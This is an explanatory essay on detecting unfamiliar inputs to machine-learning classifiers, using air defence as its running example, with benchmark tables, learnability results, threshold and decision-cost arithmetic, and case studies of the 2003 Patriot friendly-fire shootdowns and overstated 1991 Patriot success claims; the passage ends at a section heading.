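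The table shows the share of unfamiliar objects that five of the detectors missed. GRAM, the best of the 22, looks for unusual relationships between features in several layers of the network.

| Detector | Near, accepting 95% of known objects | Far, accepting 95% | Extreme, accepting 95% | Near, accepting 99% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GRAM | 36% | 20% | 0% | 55% |
| Nearest neighbour | 44% | 34% | 19% | 66% |
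| Mahalanobis distance | 48% | 37% | 20% | 68% |
| Energy | 60% | 49% | 56% | 79% |
| Softmax probability | 69% | 61% | 57% | 88% |

GRAM was perfect on unrelated photographs but missed more than a third of the near objects. That share rose to over half when the threshold was loose enough to accept 99% of known objects. GRAM also missed some far objects, including 91% of wood pellets and 58% of cigarette butts on the almond task. A person would be unlikely to mistake a cigarette butt for an almond, so human judgement is an unreliable guide to what a detector will miss.

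Near inputs are not always harder to detect than far ones. *Benchmarking Out-of-Distribution Detection for Plankton Recognition* (2025) reports that most methods did better on near inputs. Residual was excellent on far inputs but weak on near ones, while energy and ReAct were better suited to near inputs.

Systems that must first find an object in a picture can also miss an unknown object entirely. In *FindMeIfYouCan* (2025), one such system with a softmax score had an error rate, counting unknown objects labelled as known, of 32.3% on near objects and 18.7% on far ones. But it correctly reported only 11.0% of the near objects and 5.7% of the far ones as unknown. It may have failed to detect many of the far objects.

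### What the theorems rule out

*On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024), an extension of the group's 2022 conference paper, examines when more recordings of known types can solve this problem. The paper defines detection as learnable if an algorithm gets arbitrarily close to the best detector available to it as the recordings accumulate. The algorithm must do so for every combination of known and unfamiliar inputs within a stated range.

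Detection is not learnable if the range includes every possible combination. The proof relies on overlap, where known and new types sometimes produce the same reading, as at *x* = 2. Whether to accept or flag that reading depends on how common the new weapon is, and recordings of known types contain no information about that.

Fang and colleagues proved that detection can be unlearnable even when overlap is excluded, if the available detectors have limited flexibility, as neural networks of a fixed size generally do. The proof also assumes that for any input, at least one available detector would flag it, and that there is no upper limit on how many different inputs a detector may accept. For ordinary fully connected networks, detection without overlap is learnable only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital sensors have a finite number of possible readings, but that number is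 so large that the guarantee has little practical value.

Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, removed the limit on flexibility and still found that a lack of overlap is not enough to make detection learnable, which disproved a conjecture by Fang and colleagues. Detection remains difficult because recordings leave gaps. Suppose a known missile has been recorded at *x* = 1.9, 2.0 and 2.1, and an object arrives at 2.05. It could be the same missile at an unrecorded value, or a new weapon that occurs only in that gap. A detector that treats values in the gaps as known may miss the new weapon, but one that flags them will raise false alarms on the known missile.

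Garov and Chaudhuri also proved that detection is learnable when every unfamiliar input lies more than a known distance τ from every familiar one. The detector accepts everything within τ of a recording and flags the rest. It never accepts a new weapon, and its false alarms become rarer as recordings accumulate. Developers can say in advance how many recordings are enough only if they also know how widely the familiar readings can spread. Detection can also be learnable when unfamiliar inputs lie closer to familiar ones, for example if the probability distribution of a new weapon's readings is smooth enough that they cannot all fall into a narrow gap.

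In a war, the opponent influences τ. Suppose the recordings cover *x* from 1.2 to 2.8 without large gaps and the defender assumes that τ is 1. The detector then accepts everything from 0.2 to 3.8. It flags a new weapon at *x* = 4 but accepts one at 3.5, which breaks the assumption because it is only 0.7 from the nearest recording.

*GradPCA* (2025) proves more generally that for any detector and any set of known types, there is some distribution of unfamiliar inputs on which the detector does no better than guessing. No test can therefore certify a detector against every possible new weapon, though the theorem does not imply that anyone could build a weapon that produces such a distribution.

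A detector that adjusts to new data without labels also cannot always distinguish a new weapon from a change in familiar objects. *Self-Poisoning in Adaptive Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) gives an example. Suppose a detector normally flags 5% of objects and now flags 14.5%. Airliners may have started flying differently, or one object in ten may be a new weapon that always scores above the threshold, which gives 0.9 × 5% + 10% = 14.5%. If the new weapon's scores are distributed like the highest 5% of familiar scores, both situations can produce the same overall distribution of scores.

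Raising the detector's threshold until it flags 5% again is sensible in the first situation. In the second, the detector then catches only 5/14.5 of the new weapons, or about a third, where it used to catch them all. Telling the two situations apart requires labels, which means someone has to find out what some of the objects were.

### When unfamiliar data look more likely

Some detectors replace the classifier with a density model, which learns how likely each input is under the training data, and flag unlikely inputs. In principle, this should avoid discarding features that a classifier does not need. However, *Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection* (2021) describes models trained on photographs of animals and vehicles that rated pictures of house numbers as more likely than those photographs. This tends to happen when the unfamiliar pictures are simpler than the training pictures.

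*Deep Generative Models Strike Back!* (2019) summarises one explanation, which is that the unfamiliar data can lie inside the training data, with the same average but less variation. Suppose a new missile in the one-feature example also has values around 2, but with a standard deviation of 0.25 instead of 0.5. A density model that fits the first type perfectly assigns its highest density near 2, so it rates the new missile as more likely than the first type in 70% of random pairs. The AUROC is 0.30, which is worse than guessing.

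With many features, the effect can be extreme. Suppose each object has 100 independent measurements that follow bell curves with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. An object with 100 exactly average values has a density about 5 × 10²¹ times that of a typical object. Yet it would be very strange, because nearly all real objects lie at a distance of about 10 from the centre. *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2019) therefore tests whether an input's likelihood is typical of the training data, and treats unusually high values as suspicious along with unusually low ones. The test worked in several of the cases where plain likelihood had failed.

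Li and colleagues object that what counts as typical depends on what one measures. The exactly average object is far from typical in its distance from the centre, but the mean of its 100 values is 0, which is typical. Density also depends on the choice of scale, so switching from speed to its logarithm can change which objects look likely.

A better density model can be a worse detector. When researchers deliberately made a model of ImageNet features fit the familiar data less well, it steadily got better at detecting unfamiliar images. A diffusion model, the kind of network behind many image generators, failed badly at flagging pictures of textures as unfamiliar. It could often reconstruct them accurately from noisy versions, although it had never trained on them.

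Newer methods do better by using other signals from diffusion models. *DUO* (2026) reached an average AUROC of 0.835 on near images, which means it still gets about one pair in six wrong. The next best method reached 0.794.

### Larger models and other repairs

Larger pretrained models learn more features, so they are more likely to capture what is different about a new object. Li and colleagues compared networks on a difficult set of unfamiliar images that resembled familiar ones, with thresholds that accepted 95% of familiar images. The softmax score missed 77% of the unfamiliar images with a standard network and 56% with DINOv2, a very large network pretrained on internet-scale data. Even with DINOv2's features, their oracle had an error of more than 5%.

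Part of the benefit of pretraining can come from having seen the supposedly unfamiliar objects before. Li and colleagues saw a sudden improvement in models whose pretraining data included the collection the test images came from. In Yang and colleagues' experiment, CLIPN did well on cars because its pretraining captions often named the make and model. It did worse than guessing on facial expressions, perhaps because "angry" pictures in its pretraining data included things like a fist. Pretraining can't help in this way with a secret weapon, because there are no captioned pictures of it on the internet.

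The 2026 results are mixed. Krumpl and colleagues found no clear advantage for larger models in food sorting. *Mind the Way You Select Negative Texts* (2026) builds on a model trained on pictures and captions, and reports an AUROC of 0.97 on textures but 0.84 on images that resemble the known classes.

**Training on sample outliers** teaches a network to make low-confidence predictions on a chosen set of unfamiliar inputs. In Li and colleagues' test, this improved detection on most datasets but not on handwritten digits, which differed greatly from the sample outliers. It also reduced the network's accuracy on known types under new conditions by more than 10%. An air defence system trained this way might detect more new missiles but identify known ones less accurately from new angles.

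*AP-OOD* (2026), which trains on outliers, acknowledges that the chosen examples determine the detector's boundary and may not match what it encounters in use. Detectors can also perform well without sample outliers. *RankOOD* (2025) compared 34 methods, and on two of the benchmarks its own ranking-based method beat all those trained on outliers at detecting images far from the training data. On images closer to the training data, it led on one benchmark, by half a percentage point of AUROC.

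**An added "unknown" class** lets the classifier label a new weapon correctly, but developers still have to supply examples for that class. Li and colleagues trained a network on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as the "unknown" class. The network correctly put bottles and cans in that class, since they resemble cups, but did poorly on hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines. A weapon derived from a known missile is likely to resemble that missile more than any of the "unknown" examples.

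**Ensembles** combine several networks and treat disagreement among them as a warning. The networks can disagree because they had too little data to settle on one rule. As recordings of known types accumulate, they tend to learn the same rule and disagree less, even though new weapons are no less likely. In Li and colleagues' experiment with airplanes, dogs and trucks, detection got worse as the training set grew. This evidence is indirect, because they used a mathematical approximation of uncertainty over many possible networks, not a real ensemble. At *x* = 2 an ensemble cannot help in any case, because every member receives the same reading.

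Using several layers of a network can recover information that its last layers discard. *Unified Multi-Layer Subspace Modeling for Cross-Domain OOD Detection* (Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, 2026) shows that choosing the layers by testing on sample outliers is unstable. The best weights favoured early layers for some medical images and late layers for ImageNet, and they changed even between two sets of outliers that resembled the familiar data. The paper's method, PRISM, combines features from all depths and fits its score to familiar data alone. With one fixed setting, it had the best average AUROC across photographs, medical images and industrial inspection. This approach can help if the network discarded information such as an engine's heat, but not if the sensor never recorded it.

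Several independent sensors can supply the missing measurement. Suppose the new weapon at *x* = 2 looks like a known one on radar but is hotter. An infrared detector catches 80% of such weapons and the radar detector only 5%, and each has a false alarm rate of 5%. If their errors are independent, flagging anything that sets off either detector catches 1 − 0.95 × 0.20 = 81% of the new weapons and gives false alarms on 1 − 0.95² = 9.75% of familiar objects. Compared with infrared alone, adding radar raises the catch rate by one percentage point and almost doubles the false alarms. Requiring both alarms cuts the false alarm rate to 0.25% but catches only 4% of the new weapons.

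An extra sensor helps only if the new weapon looks different to it and its detector has learned features that capture the difference. An opponent who knows about both sensors can try to make the weapon resemble a known type on both, although this is harder. In Kamol and colleagues' malware test, classifiers got worse at recognising malware as it changed, and combining three views of each app recovered only part of the lost performance. The test did not measure whether the classifiers could flag a new class, and three views of the same app are probably less independent than a radar and an infrared camera.

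## From an alarm to a decision when errors cost lives

Suppose an air defence unit follows 1,000 tracks in a day, and 10 of them are new weapons. Its detector catches 60% of the new weapons and wrongly flags 5% of the other tracks. That gives about 55 alarms, 6 of them for new weapons. The other 4 new weapons are among the roughly 945 tracks the detector doesn't flag.

The alarm is still informative. It raises the chance that a track is a new weapon from 1% to about 11%, while the chance for an unflagged track falls to 0.4%. Most alarms are false because there are 99 ordinary tracks for every new weapon.

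The base rate is the share of new weapons among all tracks, and the opponent strongly influences it. In a raid where half the tracks are new weapons, 92% of the same detector's alarms would be real. Operators who had learned over quiet months that alarms are nearly always false would be wrong to dismiss them during such a raid.

Base rates can also be far below 1%. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries engaged nine ballistic missiles while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, according to the Defense Science Board. If each missile and each sortie produced one track, the detector in the example would raise 2,050 false alarms and about 5 real ones. For half the alarms to be real, the false alarm rate would have to fall from 5% to 0.013%. This calculation only illustrates the ratio, because those missiles were not new and a ballistic missile is easier to tell from an aircraft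 than a new cruise missile would be. The Board also pointed out that 60 Patriot units were watching the same sky and may have observed friendly aircraft millions of times, so even a very rare failure could lead to a shootdown.

AUROC does not reflect the base rate, because it always compares one unfamiliar input with one familiar input. *What Information Matters?* (2026) warns that AUROC can look too optimistic when unfamiliar inputs are rare, and prefers a measure that accounts for how many alarms are real.

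### Moving the threshold

A stricter threshold reduces false alarms but also catches fewer new weapons. Suppose the scores of ordinary tracks follow a bell curve, and those of new weapons follow the same curve shifted up by 1.9 standard deviations. One threshold then gives the 60% and 5% above, and other thresholds give the remaining rows.

| Ordinary tracks flagged | New weapons caught | False alarms | Real alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
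| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1% | 12% | 1 | 1.2 | 54% |
| 1% | 33% | 10 | 3.3 | 25% |
| 5% | 60% | 50 | 6.0 | 11% |
| 20% | 85% | 198 | 8.5 | 4% |
| 40% | 95% | 396 | 9.5 | 2% |

The detector has an AUROC of 0.91 whichever row its operators choose. That score would be respectable on most of the benchmarks described earlier, but an air defence crew would probably be uncomfortable with every row.

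Speed also matters, because a late alarm against a missile may be no better than none. *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026) tests detectors on software agents that learn by trial and error, and measures how long each detector takes to raise an alarm after something changes. On the harder changes, a detector could separate normal from abnormal moments well and still cross its alarm threshold late. Developers then have to decide whether they care most about this separation, false alarms or delay.

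### Setting a threshold without recordings of the weapon

Before the first encounter, nobody can fill in the column of new weapons caught. Even the false alarm rate is uncertain when there are few recordings of known types. *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* (2026), which concerns unsafe text in language models, gives a formula that applies to any detector. Developers choose a target rate *q* and set the threshold on *m* independent familiar examples. With probability 1 − δ, the true false alarm rate is then at most

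q + √(ln(2/δ) / (2m))

With a target of 5% and 95% confidence, the limit is 9.3% for a thousand examples and 6.4% for ten thousand. Successive readings from one flight are not independent, so a thousand readings from twenty flights would support a much weaker guarantee.

The formula does not limit misses, which can be very common. *ASAT* (Yamada, Vishwakarma and Vinayak, 2025) reports that detectors for the ten-type image network in OpenOOD accepted 32% to 91% of unfamiliar images when they accepted 95% of familiar ones.

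Tuning the threshold on other kinds of unusual input might work better. Dang, Delmas and colleagues (2024) ran an early large test of this idea in *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* They studied runtime safety monitors, programs that check a learned model while it is in use and block answers that look unsafe. They ran 1,728 experiments combining 24 monitors with nine threats, including new classes, blurred images and adversarial attacks. In each experiment, they set the threshold using familiar images alone or with added examples of the threat being tested, of the other eight threats, or of all nine.

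Examples of the coming threat helped most in setting the threshold. Adding examples of the other eight threats did not help reliably. When the threat was unknown, the team found it better to use familiar images alone and set the threshold to separate the classifier's right answers from its mistakes. The mixture of threats had spread the scores so widely that the resulting threshold suited none of them. In early runs, setting the threshold by a common measure called F1 made it reject every image in 116 of 864 experiments.

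The team suggested that a narrower choice of examples might work better. Mondal and Sundaramoorthi made such a choice when they picked stand-ins for their unknown base station, and their results were mixed.

Newer work still shows that thresholds chosen with one kind of unfamiliar data can be poor for another. In *From Misclassifications to Outliers*, Li, Sha and colleagues (2026) set thresholds for a network trained on 100 types of photograph, using a different photo collection as the unfamiliar data, then tested the system with handwritten digits instead. Its F1 score, which here rewards accepting correct answers and rejecting everything else, was 26.0 out of 100. Thresholds chosen with hindsight would have given 31.9. The best threshold on the softmax probability had fallen from 0.93 to 0.37, so the original setting rejected many answers that the system should have accepted.

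*ASAT*'s remedy is to keep correcting the threshold during use. People label every input that the detector flags, along with a random sample of those it accepts. If they check one accepted input in ten and find 3 unfamiliar ones, the detector has probably accepted about 30. If they also find 60 among the flagged inputs, the estimated miss rate is 30 out of 90, or a third, and the system tightens the threshold. Yamada and colleagues prove that a version of this method keeps misses below a chosen limit as long as the unfamiliar data stay the same. When the data change, misses can exceed the limit until enough new labels arrive, and the first raid with a new weapon comes before they do.

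### Unfamiliar inputs and wrong answers

A monitor can look for inputs that differ from the training data or for answers that are likely to be wrong. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions*, a survey by Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues (2024), points out that the two overlap only in part, because some unfamiliar inputs are harmless and some familiar ones are dangerous. Unfamiliar inputs and wrong answers always coincide only when a closed-set classifier meets a new weapon.

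*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, by Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), shows how much the distinction matters in an experiment on landing aircraft. A network had to locate the runway in 2,212 synthetic images and made an error in 20.2% of them. The team added three monitors. One checked whether the aircraft's position and attitude were within the limits for a normal approach. Another flagged images with unusual brightness, colour saturation, variety of pixel values or number of edges. The third compared the network's internal values with those it had produced during training when it was right.

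In the table, the first two columns of figures are shares of all images. The last follows from them.

| Monitor | Errors it let through | Correct answers it rejected | Share of rejected images that contained an error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 20.2% | 0% | – |
| Position and attitude | 15.6% | 15.9% | 22% |
| Image properties | 16.1% | 15.0% | 21% |
| Values inside the network | 16.2% | 6.6% | 38% |
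| All three | 10.5% | 31.1% | 24% |

Dario and colleagues stress that the monitors complement each other, because together they caught about half of the errors. But they also rejected 41% of the images. Rejecting the same number at random would have left errors in 12.0% of all images, not much worse than the 10.5% left by the monitors. The monitor of image properties did hardly better than chance by itself, since 21% of the images it flagged as unusual contained errors, against 20% of images in general.

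The ranking reversed when the team damaged the images. With slight random noise, the network was wrong on 31.9% of them. The monitor of image properties caught every error, but only because it rejected almost every image. The monitor of values inside the network rejected far fewer images but caught only about one error in eight. So the monitor that was best at finding ordinary mistakes did poorly in unfamiliar conditions. The team concludes that such monitors still reject too many correct answers for safety-critical use.

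Li, Sha and colleagues score the familiarity of the input and the reliability of the answer separately, and their system accepts an answer only if each score passes its own threshold. Even with thresholds chosen in hindsight, this raised the best F1 score only from 67.4 to 67.7 on images close to the training data, which correspond to new weapons that resemble old ones. On more distant images, the score rose from 57.0 to 59.2.

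### When firing pays

Neither kind of monitor determines whether to fire. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) warns against treating a detector's metrics as a guarantee of safety and notes that most research covers only the learned component, not the system around it.

Suppose a missed attack costs 10 and a wrongful engagement, say of a friendly aircraft, costs 20. Let *p* be the probability that the object is a threat, and assume that firing always stops it. Firing then costs 20(1 − *p*) on average and holding fire costs 10*p*. Firing is the better choice when

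20(1 − p) < 10p, which means p > 2/3

For other costs, the limit is the cost of a wrongful engagement divided by the sum of that cost and the cost of a missed attack. If a missed attack had a cost of 1,000 because the missile might carry a nuclear warhead, firing would be justified above a probability of 2%. The 11% chance after an alarm is far too low to justify firing in the first case but more than enough in the second. We cannot determine which costs are right from recordings of past tracks.

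The rule can give the wrong decision if the probability it uses is wrong. In the earlier one-feature example, a closed-set classifier gave the object at *x* = 8 a probability of 0.98 of belonging to the first type. If that type is a missile, the rule strongly favours firing, with an expected loss of 0.4 against 9.8 for holding. But the object lies 12 standard deviations from the average recorded missile, and the classifier has no data on objects like it. Suppose only one in three such objects is hostile. The expected loss is then 13.3 for firing and 3.3 for holding.

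The same error can also hide an attack. If the classifier assigns a new cruise missile a 0.98 probability of being an airliner, a crew applying the rule will confidently hold fire.

A crew can often check before deciding, such as by repeating the radio query or asking another unit. Suppose the check adds a loss of 0.5, mostly from the delay, and always reveals what the object is. It is worthwhile when the expected losses from firing and from holding are both above 0.5, which is when *p* lies between 0.05 and 0.975. A flagged track at 0.11 is therefore worth checking. A track that the classifier scores at 0.98 as a missile falls just outside the range, so if that confidence is false, it can lead the crew to skip a check they badly need.

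### No safe default

A self-driving car can usually respond to an uncertain detection by slowing down, which does little harm. Ferreira and colleagues describe an emergency braking system that stops the car for a pedestrian but slows it only slightly for a moving vehicle. Stopping for every detected object would make the car nearly useless, but it would seldom kill anyone. A pilot who distrusts a runway detector can usually abort the landing and try again.

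An air defence crew that holds fire may let a missile through to the people it protects. This became a practical problem in Iraq after a Patriot battery shot down a second allied aircraft. Hawley (2017), an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory, recounts in *Patriot Wars* that the US Air Force then barred Patriot units from firing without its specific approval, even in self-defence. A ballistic missile often leaves too little time to get approval, so the order in effect took Patriot out of action. No more ballistic missiles came, which Hawley attributes to luck.

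### One minute to decide

In 2003, Patriot identified targets using fixed criteria that people had programmed, rather than criteria learned from examples. Even so, the two shootdowns show what can follow from a wrong label.

The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) gives the fullest official account of the first shootdown. The Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait when a symbol on a Patriot crew's display indicated an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them. The crew had about one minute to decide. They sent a radio query and got no reply, so they fired.

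The aircraft's transponder should have answered the Patriot battery's query, but it had a fault, probably in its power supply, that the aircrew did not know about. The battery could not send a simpler, unencrypted query because nobody had loaded the codes. Its communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, so the battery's crew had only a radio relay through a neighbouring battery and no wider picture of the airspace. The British board of inquiry thought that such a picture would probably have helped them recognise a friendly aircraft with a broken transponder.

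The board also criticised the criteria for an anti-radiation missile, which were very broad because they covered the many models available worldwide. In effect, the programmers had chosen a loose threshold to avoid missing any missile, and a descending Tornado met it. The board wanted tighter criteria based on the missiles that Iraq was known to have. That would have reduced false alarms but made an unexpected missile easier to miss.

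If the crew had waited, the Tornado's flight path would have changed and the system would probably have reclassified it. But the Army had trained Patriot crews to react quickly and fire early. If the Tornado had been a missile, it would have been heading for the battery, and waiting would have been dangerous.

Official accounts differ in emphasis. According to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), US Central Command found that the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" and within the rules, and attributed the misidentification to the transponder. The minister Caplin (2004) told the British Parliament that the transponder was one of several causes, along with the broad criteria and weak rules of engagement. Caplin's account fits the evidence better, since the transponder fault alone would not have led anyone to fire.

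The second shootdown happened after commanders had added a human check by keeping the launchers on standby until someone had taken another look. Radar interference then produced a false track that the system labelled a ballistic missile. According to Hawley, the officer in charge ordered the batteries to bring their launchers to ready, meaning only to prepare. The batteries were in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. The officer either did not know about the automatic mode or forgot it under pressure. There was no ballistic missile for the interceptor to hit, but its seeker detected a US Navy F-18.

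The Army already had reasons to doubt the labels. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) reports that operational tests had shown Patriot misclassifying tracks, but that this information never reached crew training. An Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) says that too few aircraft were identified reliably in past exercises. The briefing recommended running the systems manually and avoiding batteries that operate alone.

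Nine of the US Patriot units' 11 engagements were against real missiles, a higher share than the two-thirds in the example, yet Hawley called the rate of friendly fire unacceptable in a 2007 report. Preferring no engagements at all to those 11 would mean counting a wrongful engagement as worse than 4.5 missed attacks. More likely, critics believed that the Army could have avoided the two errors without losing the nine interceptions.

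### What the operator can add

The Defense Science Board concluded that Patriot operators needed more control over the system. Hawley also argued for this in 2007, but he was less optimistic ten years later. People are poor at watching a system that is nearly always right and stepping in when it is wrong. One general described the job to Hawley as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic." Hawley writes that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automated, even if a person has to approve each shot.

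After 2003, crews learned to question the system's labels, and the Army added cases like the shootdowns to their training. Similar errors still occurred in later tests, especially when events departed from the script, as they almost always would with a new weapon.

More human control also has a drawback when many missiles arrive at once. Hawley accepts that operators could not keep up with a large salvo, and that a crew that trusts the automation too little can fail as badly as one that trusts it too much. The detector in the first example would add to the operators' workload. If its 55 alarms came within an hour and each took a minute to review, one operator would have almost no time for anything else. Some short-range systems allow only six seconds, which is too short for any such review.

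The display also matters. The crew saw the Tornado as a missile symbol, and a symbol alone does not show how loosely an object fits the type or which evidence is missing. A warning that the track was unlike any recorded missile might have made the crew hesitate. But the Tornado's flight met the programmed criteria, so a detector that used the same measurements might not have raised an alarm.

### The case for an imperfect monitor

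A detector can be useful even if most of its alarms are false, provided that an alarm leads to a check with little downside and not directly to a shot. Suppose a classifier has labeled all 10 new weapons in the first example as harmless. Without a detector, the crew holds fire on every one, and the missed attacks add up to a loss of 100. With the detector, the crew makes 55 checks at a loss of 0.5 each, or about 28, and still misses 4 attacks, which adds 40. The total loss is 68. A threshold that flags 1% of ordinary tracks would bring the total to 73, and one that flags 20% would bring it to 118.

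The benefit of checking alarms depends on the base rate. With the losses assumed here, checking is worthwhile only if more than 5% of alarms are real. With nine missiles in 41,000 sorties, the checks would cause losses of about 1,030 and prevent losses of 54. The crew would do better to switch the detector off, or to use a far stricter threshold until intelligence indicated an attack.

It also depends on the people who make the checks. If they recognised only 3 of the 6 flagged weapons because of time pressure, the total would rise from 68 to 98, almost as high as without the detector. If they recognised all 6 but fired on 2 of the 50 harmless tracks, the total would be 108.

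## How an engagement comes to be recorded as a success

Observers infer the outcome of an engagement from radar traces, flashes in the sky and reports from the ground, and they can get it wrong. People who reuse the record still tend to treat the outcome as a fact.

Suppose 40% of shots destroy their target. Observers log 95% of these as successes, but they also log half of the misses as successes, perhaps because an interceptor exploded near the target just before they lost sight of it. The share of logged successes that are real is

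0.40 × 0.95 / (0.40 × 0.95 + 0.60 × 0.50) = 0.38 / 0.68 = 56%

Out of 100 shots, the log contains 68 apparent successes, meaning engagements recorded as successful on inconclusive evidence. Only 38 of them actually succeeded, and nobody can tell from the log which ones.

A new weapon makes this worse. If the defence destroys only 10% of the new weapons and observers make the same errors, they will log 54.5% of engagements as successes, and only 17% of those will be real. The defence will be a quarter as effective as before, but its logged success rate will have fallen only from 68% to 54.5%.

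Analysts could correct the logged rate if they knew *b*, the share of misses that observers log as successes:

true success rate = (0.68 − b) / (0.95 − b)

This gives 40% if *b* is 0.5, but 51% if *b* is 0.4 and 23% if it is 0.6. To estimate *b*, analysts need shots whose results they know from better evidence, such as recovered wreckage or high-speed film. The US Army had very little of either after the 1991 Gulf War.

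### The Patriot's falling score

In the Gulf War, Iraq fired modified Scud ballistic missiles at Israel and Saudi Arabia, and Patriot units tried to shoot them down. *Technical Debate over Patriot Performance in the Gulf War* (Sullivan, Fenstermacher and colleagues, 1999), a review that grew out of an American Physical Society panel, reports that the Patriots engaged about 44 Scuds. An engagement here means a battery launched at least one interceptor at a Scud, whatever the result.

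Like the Patriot of 2003, the 1991 version did not learn from examples. Its case still shows how engagement records become inaccurate, because congressional investigators examined its records in unusual detail.

On 15 February 1991, President Bush told workers at Raytheon, the Patriot's manufacturer, "Forty-two Scuds engaged, 41 intercepted!" (*New US House Committee Report Will Say Patriot Missile Failed*, The Christian Science Monitor). The Army's early figure was 45 out of 47 (Lewis and Postol, 1993, *Video Evidence on the Effectiveness of Patriot during the 1991 Gulf War*), and official claims then fell in stages.

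| Date and source | Share of engagements | What counted |
| --- | --- | --- |
| February 1991, President Bush | 98% | Scud "intercepted" |
| March 1991, Army | 96% | Overall success |
| May 1991, Army | 69% | Overall success |
| April 1992, Army | 59% | Warhead destroyed or disabled, or its threat to the defended area averted |
| April 1992, Army | 52% | Warhead destroyed or disabled |
| April 1992, Army | 25% | The same, with "high confidence" |
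| September 1992, congressional auditors | 9% | The same, with strong evidence |

The missiles had all landed by March 1991, so these changes came from new readings of the evidence and from stricter definitions of success.

The last figure comes from the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress. The published summary of GAO's *Operation Desert Storm* (1992) applies the 9% to Patriot launches in one place and to engagements in another. Sullivan and colleagues report that the Army had high confidence in about 11 warhead kills, and that GAO found strong evidence for only about 4 of them. The 9% is therefore a share of all engagements, since 4 is 9% of 44 engagements, while 9% of the 158 interceptors launched would be 14.

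Strong evidence included a recovered Scud with Patriot fragments or fragment holes in it, or radar data showing the Scud slowing sharply and shedding debris after the intercept. For the other 7 high-confidence kills, the Army had weaker evidence, such as data showing that an interceptor had come close. The Patriot's deputy project manager told GAO that "high confidence" meant only more confidence than in the other engagements.

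### What the computer and the crews reported

A Patriot interceptor of that time exploded near its target and sprayed metal pellets, which were effective to about 5 to 10 metres. The ground computer displayed a "probable kill" when it detected that the interceptor had detonated near the target's predicted position. It could not detect whether any pellets had hit the warhead.

The Patriot's chief engineer told GAO that the fuze could set off the interceptor at up to six times the required distance, with little or no chance of a kill, but "the system would still record a kill". The pellets spread over an area that grows with the square of the distance, so at six times the distance they are 1/36 as dense.

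Reuven Pedatzur, an Israeli defence analyst, testified that on the Patriots' first day of operation in Israel, the batteries reported hits on missiles that then exploded on the ground. According to his testimony in the House Committee on Government Operations' *Performance of the Patriot Missile in the Gulf War*, a reported hit meant only that the interceptor had detonated where and when it was supposed to.

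Better data were scarce because American units did not routinely record what their radars detected. Commanders feared that recording devices might cause the system to malfunction. Operators could print out some tracking data by pressing a button, but few did so under fire. *Evaluation of U.S. Army Assessment of Patriot Antitactical Missile Effectiveness* (Hildreth, 1992), a study for Congress, found tracking printouts for only about a fifth of the claimed warhead kills. The printouts showed that the interceptor had detonated on its target in just one case.

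The Army filled many of the gaps with a spreadsheet that staff in Texas had compiled from telephone calls. In *Operation Desert Storm*, GAO's April testimony to Congress, Davis (1992) reported that in several instances Patriot operators claimed to have destroyed more warheads than the number of missiles Iraq had launched. In others, the notes of the call described a Scud as diverted, but the spreadsheet listed it as destroyed. The officer responsible for the spreadsheet was not surprised by these discrepancies, because he had kept it to follow events and never meant it as an analysis of performance.

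Hildreth uses another case to show that memory is less reliable than recordings. In 1988 the US cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people. Officers misremembered whether the aircraft had been climbing or descending, and only the ship's radar tapes revealed the error. One operator reported pressing the correct button a few times when he had pressed the wrong one 23 times.

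### No damage as proof of a kill

Every time the Army claimed a warhead kill, it cited the absence of ground damage as evidence, reasoning that a live warhead would have exploded and left traces. The strength of this evidence depends on how often an unintercepted warhead also leaves no reported damage.

Lewis and Postol note that fewer than one in four Scuds reportedly caused casualties or significant damage, mainly because the missiles were so inaccurate. Suppose, then, that 75% of the warheads that survive an engagement leave no reported damage, and that destroyed warheads never cause any. If the chance of a kill was 40% beforehand, the absence of damage raises it only to

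0.40 / (0.40 + 0.60 × 0.75) = 47%

In a dense city, perhaps only 10% of surviving warheads would go unnoticed, and the same calculation gives 87%. The 75% is rough because the Scuds that caused no damage include any that Patriots destroyed. But the calculation shows why a lack of reported damage is much stronger evidence of a kill in Tel Aviv than in the Saudi desert. Hildreth found that in about a fifth of the claimed kills, the warhead might have been heading for open or thinly populated land.

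The search for damage was also limited. For Saudi Arabia, the Army relied on a draft report by one engineer who spent 24 days there, covered about a third of the engagements and reached each site days or weeks after the impact. By then people had often filled in the craters and removed the debris. Davis points out that some units never looked for damage, yet the report assumed that a Patriot had destroyed the warhead unless someone found damage. One photograph of a supposedly disabled warhead showed a fuel tank.

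Scuds that no Patriot had engaged provide a rough control group. Some of these also broke up in flight and landed as duds or only partly burned. When a Patriot had fired, the Army counted such outcomes as signs of a kill. On 19 January, before any Patriots were operational in Israel, a Scud warhead hit a building in Tel Aviv without exploding and was recovered intact from a jewellery shop. If a battery had fired at that missile, the Army would probably have counted the engagement as a success under its method.

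Hildreth concluded that the Army seemed to resolve gaps and contradictions in the data in favour of a kill. The scorers were officials from the Patriot programme and related Army offices, with paid support from Raytheon, so they had an interest in the result. In one engagement, however, the Army could have claimed a success under its own rules and chose not to.

### The Army's case and the limits of the evidence

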